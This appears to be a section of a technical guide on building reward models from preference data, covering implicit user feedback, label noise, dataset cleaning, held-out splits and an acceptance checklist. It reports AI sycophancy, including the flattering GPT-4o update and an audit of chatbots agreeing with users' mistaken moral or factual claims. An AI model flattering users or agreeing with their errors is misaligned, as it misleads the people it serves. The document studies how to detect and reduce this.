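If silence counts as dislike, 35% of users appear satisfied with factual answers and only 4.5% with chat, although users actually liked chat more. It would also be wrong to assume that the same share of silent users was satisfied in both cases, because the true shares are 54% for factual answers and 90% for chat.

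The proposed method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each response. One is the chance p that the user liked it, and the other is the chance t that a satisfied user would react. For a response without a reaction:

P(liked, given silence) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the factual answers, this gives 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.65, or 54%, so a silent factual answer counts as 54% liked and 46% disliked in training. The method keeps recalculating these weights as its estimates of p and t change, until training ends.

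A log, however, records only how often people copy, which is p × t. A copying rate of 4.5% could mean that 90% of users were satisfied and 5% of those copied, or that 5% were satisfied and 90% of those copied. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated weights are correct, but the log alone doesn't guarantee correct weights. A project can get the missing information by asking a random sample of users for each kind of request whether they were satisfied.

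The experiments used simulated silence. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known ratings, hid many of the positive ones and tested how well each method recovered the original ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
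| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

By this measure, four of the older correction methods did worse on HelpSteer than counting silence as dislike, and two did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM was somewhat better than the best of them on all three datasets. Its advantage over no correction shrank as more satisfied users reacted, falling on UltraFeedback from about 0.65 when 10% of them reacted to 0.10 when 90% did. The method also assumes that a reaction always means approval. It would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because the users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up did like them.

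### Training on replies without labels

In March 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich skipped labels and the reward model altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a chatbot the user's next message as a hint and measure how the hint changes the probability of each token in the original response:

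signal for a token = log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

Suppose a draft email begins with "Hey", and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal tone." If using this reply as a hint lowers the model's probability of "Hey" from 40% to 10%, the signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in similar emails. If the user instead replies with an unrelated arithmetic question, the probability changes very little, so most neutral replies have little effect on training and don't need a classifier to filter them out.

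Training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.9% to 85.0%. With random WildChat conversations, the scores were 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but also got slightly worse on the hard prompts. Training it to imitate the logged responses instead halved its AlpacaEval 2 score, from 37.9% to 18.9%.

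These gains are modest but real, and the data needed no labelling. The method still learns from whatever users ask for, including flattery and harmful help, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that it cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. A team that trains a reward model can at least test it before the chatbot changes.

### Using the signals in the invented project

Suppose the invented project's 600,000 eligible conversations average three responses each. At Meta's rate, those 1.8 million responses would receive about 1,800 hearts. They would also receive 1.2 million follow-up messages, of which about 204,000 would be negative and 12,000 positive at the rates in Peng's first sample. Complaints are therefore the largest source of clear user signals, and they are most useful for finding snippets. The project can cut a conversation just before the response that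 drew the complaint, generate new candidates and let annotators choose between them. It should exclude these snippets from estimates about overall traffic, as it does with those chosen by score spread.

The project can also test whether these signals reflect response quality. In 1,000 of its pairs, one response comes from the log, which also records the user's reaction to it. Annotators judge these pairs without seeing that reaction. If they reject the logged response in 70% of the cases where the user complained and 50% of the others, complaints carry some information about quality. At WildChat's rate there would be about 170 complaints, enough to detect a gap that large. If the gap is close to zero, someone should read the conversations before using complaints as labels, since the users may have been objecting to something the annotators missed.

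## Finding bad labels and checking the finished dataset

The invented project now has 14,000 judgments. If its annotators are right 80% of the time, as earlier sections assumed, about 2,800 are wrong, and nobody knows which. The damage depends mostly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose that careful annotators would choose response A with probability p, and that a share ε of the labels is then reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A is:

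observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The reward model learns a score gap that fits this share. Here are the results for a clear preference and a weak one:

| Labels reversed | True preference of 95%: share observed | Score gap learned | True preference of 60%: share observed | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 77% | 1.21 | 56% | 0.24 |
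| 30% | 68% | 0.75 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Random errors weaken the preference in the data, but the better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. On close pairs, reversing 20% of the labels loses as much information as replacing 40% of them with random guesses. With 20% reversed, 14,000 judgments on such pairs carry about as much information as 5,000 careful ones.

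Systematic labelling errors can teach the reward model a false preference. If 80% of annotators prefer a certain kind of polished wrong answer to the correct one, the model learns a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. Some systematic errors do little harm, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on graded preferences and reports RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6% when the grades are systematically shifted, compared with 84.3% without noise, presumably because a shifted grade usually still favours the same response. Replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

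Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage done by wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but guessing, which is right 50% of the time, already achieves 71% of a 70% peak. The predicted preferences also moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, because the reward model had been overconfident, so a well-calibrated model may still have been trained on bad labels.

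In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the shrinking score gap on HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one point. The scores' correlation with response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

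The harm also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps erased nearly everything the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with random errors may underestimate the harm. But Wu reversed every label in the narrowest group, and real annotators get many close pairs right, so that result may overstate it.

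### How noisy public datasets are

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a sample when a classifier's prediction confidently contradicts the recorded label. The estimate is the number of flagged samples divided by the total:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
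|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF almost certainly does not mean that 39% of its pairs have the wrong winner. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the tool presumably classified each response separately as chosen or rejected. A classifier given only the Lisbon list with the hiking boots can't compare it with the other list. A rejected answer to one question may also be better than the chosen answer to another.

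If 39% of the pairs had randomly reversed labels, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the labels in a similar test set. Wu's smaller model stayed above 61% even after training with another 30% of the labels reversed, which suggests that fewer than 39% were randomly reversed to begin with. The labels are still far from clean, since 50 new participants in the same study agreed with them only 56% of the time.

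The low figures need as much caution. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and a classifier can learn a mistake that model always makes and so fail to flag it. The datasets also have different kinds of labels. The PKU-SafeRLHF labels in this work describe how severe a harm is, which may be easier to predict than which of two answers someone prefers.

### Finding the suspects

Automatic methods cannot identify wrong labels with certainty, but they can produce a list of suspects. Yeh and Li compared 13 methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They fall into these groups:

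| Approach | What makes a pair suspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score | Repeats one model's biases |
| Reward gap | Reward models trained on the same dataset give the pair one of the smallest or most negative gaps | May have learned the errors they should find |
| Committee vote | Most, or all, of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | The models may share the same biases |
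| Prompt heuristics | The prompt looks too simple or repetitive, or hardly helps to predict the response | Most of these rules ignore the label |

The reward-gap method misses wrong labels that the reward model has memorised, because the model scores those pairs as they were labelled. Yeh and Li averaged the gaps from eight models with different random seeds, which reduces chance variation but not memorisation. A project can avoid this problem by dividing its training pairs into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four.

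Many suspects will have correct labels. Assume that 20% of the project's labels are wrong, and that a model judge makes mistakes independently of the annotators. The judge flags every pair on which it disagrees with the label:

| Judge's accuracy | Pairs flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels after reversing all suspects | Wrong labels after removing all suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
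| 70% | 38% | 37% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 10% | 3% |

Reversing every label that the judge disputes gives the same dataset as using the judge's labels throughout, so it helps only if the judge is more accurate than the annotators. Removing the disputed pairs keeps only those on which the judge and the annotators agree, which lowers the error rate even if the judge is mediocre. However, removal also discards many correct labels, mostly on difficult pairs, and leaves in any mistakes that the judge shares.

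### Relabelling, removing and changing the loss

Relabelling is the safest treatment because a person looks at the pair again. The new annotator should not see the old label or know that the pair is suspect. In the invented project, relabelling 900 suspect pairs would add about 6% to the labelling budget. If a 90% accurate judge had flagged those pairs, about 620 of their old labels would be wrong, compared with 180 in a random 900. If the new annotator disagrees with the old label, a third annotator can decide, or the project can keep both judgments as a soft label.

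Down-weighting keeps a suspect pair in training but at a lower weight, perhaps a third of normal. It suits pairs that nobody has time to recheck. Pan and colleagues go further and leave out the worst-fitting samples. Their method compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar responses and drops a set share of samples, chosen to match the estimated noise. With 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, it explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training and 28% for the best alternative. It works on single responses rather than pairs and, like RLTHF, can miss mistakes that labellers make consistently.

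Another approach changes the loss and leaves the labels alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for DPO, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In the opening example, 77% of labels favour A after 20% have been reversed. With ε set to 20%, the corrected loss is smallest at a gap of 2.94, which recovers the true 95%. But the correction requires the right noise rate. If only 10% of the labels had been reversed, 86% would favour A, and correcting for 20% would make the gap grow without limit. The *Guide* says that most real noise rates lie between 5% and 20%, and it would be easy to mistake one end of that range for the other.

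The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a reversed label separately for each pair, based on the pair's content and the relation between its responses. This is more realistic, but the method must use the same labels to estimate both the preferences and the chance that each label is wrong.

### What cleaning achieved in PrefCleanBench

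Yeh and Li tested their 13 methods on four preference datasets by training Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored the resulting chatbots' answers. These are the average scores for some of the methods, where higher is better:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
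| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gaps: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Most of the six disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six disagree: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
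| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the best average score on all four datasets. Reversing the same pairs halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing them also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and the four datasets, but in only 11 of 16 cases with four other base models.

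The size of these effects is less certain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models rejected cut the score to 3.27, yet removing those pairs along with many others raised it to 8.48. There is no obvious reason why removing fewer pairs would do so much harm, so some of the difference may come from unstable training. The methods also ranked differently when GPT-4o was the judge. By share of wins and ties against the chatbot trained on uncleaned data, committee removal came first only on HelpSteer2, although each comparison used just 200 prompts.

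These results are also a poor basis for choosing a removal rate. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of the data when using reward gaps, but only six of the 16 combinations of dataset and removal rate they tested scored higher than no cleaning, and none of the six used UltraFeedback.

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and 50 that it had kept. The problem with the rejected pairs was often a poor prompt rather than a wrong label. Examples include a greeting, a vague question and a request for product descriptions without any product data. Reversing the label can't fix such a pair. Keeping only complex prompts, a rule that doesn't use the label, also worked better than no cleaning on three datasets, so part of the committee's success may come from filtering prompts.

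Changing the loss did not remove the need to clean the data. PrefCleanBench included rDPO, a form of the noise correction above. On uncleaned data, rDPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and committee removal improved rDPO's results every time.

Xu and colleagues found that chatbots trained on the reversed human labels from their RLTHF experiments improved more than chatbots trained on the original labels. But in PrefCleanBench, reversing labels chosen by reward gap lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two projects differed in how they chose which labels to reverse and how they measured success, so reversal may sometimes work, but a team would have to test it on its own data.

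### Whether a committee removes minority views

A label that conflicts with the scores of a committee of reward models may be careless, or it may reflect an unusual preference, and the scores cannot show which. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed recipes and 30% prefer short ones, and all of them judge carefully. If the committee always scores the detailed recipe higher, removing the labels that conflict with its scores deletes the whole minority. The remaining labels all favour detailed recipes, so the reward model learns a certainty instead of a score gap of 0.85. The same thing happens when some of the minority labels are errors. In the earlier example with a true preference of 95%, removal would leave only labels that favour A.

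PrefCleanBench could not detect this harm. Its scores come from GPT-4o and another public reward model, which may share preferences with the committee. A chatbot that moves towards the preferences such models have in common will score better on both tests. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 examples and found strong agreement, but 50 examples from one dataset are weak evidence about minorities. They also acknowledge that, without known right answers, they cannot count the correct labels that each method removed. Because they trained chatbots directly, their results do not show which method makes the best reward model.

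The invented project should therefore use the committee only to choose which pairs to recheck. It should also compare the share of suspect labels across languages, topics and annotators. If 8% of English labels are suspect but 25% of Polish ones are, the committee may just judge Polish poorly.

### Training on single labels and testing on unanimous ones

An experiment at Meta suggests that a project can save money on training labels and spend it on the test set. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set drawn from real traffic. They trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the unanimous labels, every individual label including the conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. They used a pointwise model, which scores each response separately like the reward models described so far, and a pairwise model, which reads both responses together.

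| Training labels | Pointwise, tested on one random label per pair | Pointwise, tested on unanimous pairs | Pairwise, tested on one random label per pair | Pairwise, tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every individual label | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

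The three kinds of training data gave about equal results, even though using one random label per pair requires only a third of the judgments. For the pointwise model, the benefit of training was clear only on the unanimous test set. The same models seemed to gain between 0 and 1.2 points when tested on single labels.

Noise in the test labels explains part of this. If test labels are right 80% of the time, a real gain of 4 points appears as 2.4 points. Split pairs are also often close or divisive, so they leave less room for improvement.

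A test set limited to unanimous pairs has its own bias, because it leaves out the pairs on which people disagree. A project should report both figures. Nie and colleagues measured how engaging a reply was, and they also warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### Keeping the held-out set separate

A project has to set aside its test set before anyone looks for bad labels. If it removes from the test set every pair whose label a judge model disputes, that judge will score 100% on the rest, and any reward model with similar biases will score higher too. Annotators can correct a test label after looking at the pair again, but no model should decide which pairs stay in the test set.

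The project should put all of a user's data in either the training set or the held-out set, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. If it splits individual pairs at random and holds out 10%, a user with ten snippets has a 65% chance of appearing in both sets. Snippets from the same conversation, pairs from the same ranking and near-duplicates also need to stay together. Nie and colleagues use separate sets of conversations for training and offline evaluation.

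In the hypothetical project, the team could hold out 10% of users, who account for about 1,000 pairs, and have three annotators label each pair. The other 1,000 pairs in the overlap set would stay in training. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, all three will agree on about 520 of the held-out pairs. An accuracy of 70% on those 520 pairs would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

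Even a clean split measures performance only on data collected in the same way. As the section on sampling showed, Meta's reward models scored only 56–62% on later batches of stored chats. On live chats they did even worse:

| Latest batch in training (2024) | Live chats: that batch | Live chats: next batch |
|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November | 62.8% | 54.6% |

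The September and October reward models did no better than guessing on the next batch. A team that collects labels in several batches should test the reward model on each new batch before adding it to the training data. Otherwise, the team may trust the reward model on kinds of conversation where its scores are nearly useless.

### Length, emojis and language

The next check is to compare how common certain surface features are in chosen and rejected responses. Nie and colleagues do this with features that are either yes-or-no, such as whether a reply contains "I feel like", or numeric, such as how many emojis it has. They also track these features in the chatbot's output after every stage of training. When one version began to overuse emojis, they changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer.

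The checks should also cover language. Meta's reward model scored English replies higher even when people wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected extra preference pairs to correct this and also added new examples to the chatbot's training. Replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. An audit of the whole dataset might have missed the problem if Hindi made up only a few per cent of it, so the comparison should cover each language separately.

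A difference between chosen and rejected responses isn't necessarily a fault. If the longer response wins 58% of the time, annotators may be rewarding useful detail. To check, the project can look at pairs where the user asked for something short, as in the Lisbon example. If longer responses win there too, there is a problem with the labels.

A more general test is to train a simple model on only the differences in length, emojis, lists and headings between the two responses in each pair. If it correctly predicts 62% of the held-out labels and the full reward model predicts 65%, the reward model may have learned little beyond style. The project should then add more pairs whose responses are matched on these features before buying more labels of the same kind.

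### Agreement with users' mistakes

Annotators may also favour responses that agree with the user, an obvious bias to audit for after the flattering GPT-4o update. A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so counting agreement is not enough. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore check both whether the user's claim is valid and whether the response supports it.

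Their procedure, which a project can copy, uses a language model as the grader:

1. Find the claims in the user's message, and drop pairs without any.
2. Label each claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or impossible to verify.
3. Rate each response on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit support.
4. Subtract the share of pairs in which the chosen response is less agreeable from the share in which it is more agreeable.
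5. Repeat the calculation for each kind of claim.

The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples and matched a panel of experts on 93% of another 99. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied it to three datasets. The last column includes only agreement that the grader marked as inappropriate.

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | Difference | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
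|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Much of the annotators' preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Chosen responses were also less likely than rejected ones to challenge a valid claim. This is evidence against the idea that annotators just like flattery.

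However, some categories are worse than the averages. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, chosen responses in Chatbot Arena were 23.4 points more agreeable. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was also generally stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

A reward model could also learn the wrong rule from good labels. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" predicts the chosen response fairly well, and the model may apply that rule when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting the data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. They did not train models on these preference labels, so they have not shown how much flattery such a dataset produces or how much of it reweighting would prevent.

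The hypothetical project may have too few relevant pairs for a precise audit. If a quarter of its 10,000 snippets contain a claim and a fifth of those claims are mistaken, it has 500 pairs to examine, and the difference would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The team could write another 200 pairs in which one response politely corrects the user and the other agrees with the mistake. The trial reward model should prefer the correction in nearly all of them.

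### Training a trial reward model

Training a small reward model takes little effort compared with making 14,000 judgments, and it can reveal problems that counting labels won't. The project should train one model on the original labels and another on the cleaned ones, then test both on the same held-out set. If cleaning doesn't improve the result, the original labels are the safer choice because they preserve more disagreement.

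The team should break down accuracy by language, conversation length and response source. It should also check the score gaps, because in Wu's experiment, tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the damage from reversing 10% of the labels. A narrow average gap doesn't prove that the labels are noisy, since the responses may be equally good, but the team should investigate if the gap drops suddenly from one batch to the next.

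Training on half the data and then on all of it shows whether more labels would help. Shen and colleagues found that larger datasets raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source but often did not improve scores on RewardBench. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. If accuracy barely improves between 4,500 and 9,000 pairs, the next labeling budget should go to different kinds of snippets.

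The last test is a small-scale version of how the reward model will be used in training. For each of 200 held-out snippets, the current policy writes 16 responses, the trial model selects the one it scores highest, and annotators compare that response with a random one of the 16. The trial model's own scores can't replace the annotators' judgments. Wu ran a similar test with 64 responses, using a reward model trained with half its labels reversed. The score of the selected response kept rising as the model had more responses to choose from, even though its picks were no better than random.

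Someone should also read the finished file, because software can reverse labels too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback whose correction changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release. Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose reversed labels. Wu secretly swapped the responses that 50 participants had chosen and rejected, then asked them to explain their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many wrote reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. A reliable check is to trace a record from the annotator's click to the chosen response in the training file. If 100 random records contain no error, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

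### An acceptance check for the invented project

The team should set its thresholds before it sees the results. The thresholds below are invented. A medical chatbot would need stricter ones for factual errors than a casual chatbot would.

| Check | Accept the dataset if (invented thresholds) | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Every conversation was eligible when it took place, and no user has since deleted it | Remove the conversation and all its pairs |
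| Separation | No user, conversation or near-duplicate group appears in both training and held-out data | Split the data again and retrain the trial model |
| Stored labels | 100 records traced from click to file contain no errors | Fix the software and rebuild the file |
| Position | The left-hand response wins 49–51% of judgments | Check the random order, then individual annotators |
| Agreement | Kappa before filtering is at least 0.3 overall and 0.2 in each language group | Read 100 disputed pairs and revise the guidelines |
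| Removed pairs | At most 10% of all pairs and 15% of any stratum | Restore pairs and relabel them instead |
| Quality of removal | Annotators who don't know the old labels find at least 60% of 200 removed pairs wrong or unusable | Stop removing pairs by that method |
| Style | The reward model beats the simple style model by at least 5 points | Add pairs matched for length and format |
| Mistaken claims | Chosen responses are no more than 6 points more agreeable than rejected ones | Have experts relabel these pairs |
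| Held-out accuracy | At least 70% on unanimous pairs, and 60% in every stratum | Collect labels where accuracy is lowest |
| Choosing from 16 responses | The trial model's pick beats a random response in at least 60% of 200 comparisons | Do not start reinforcement learning |
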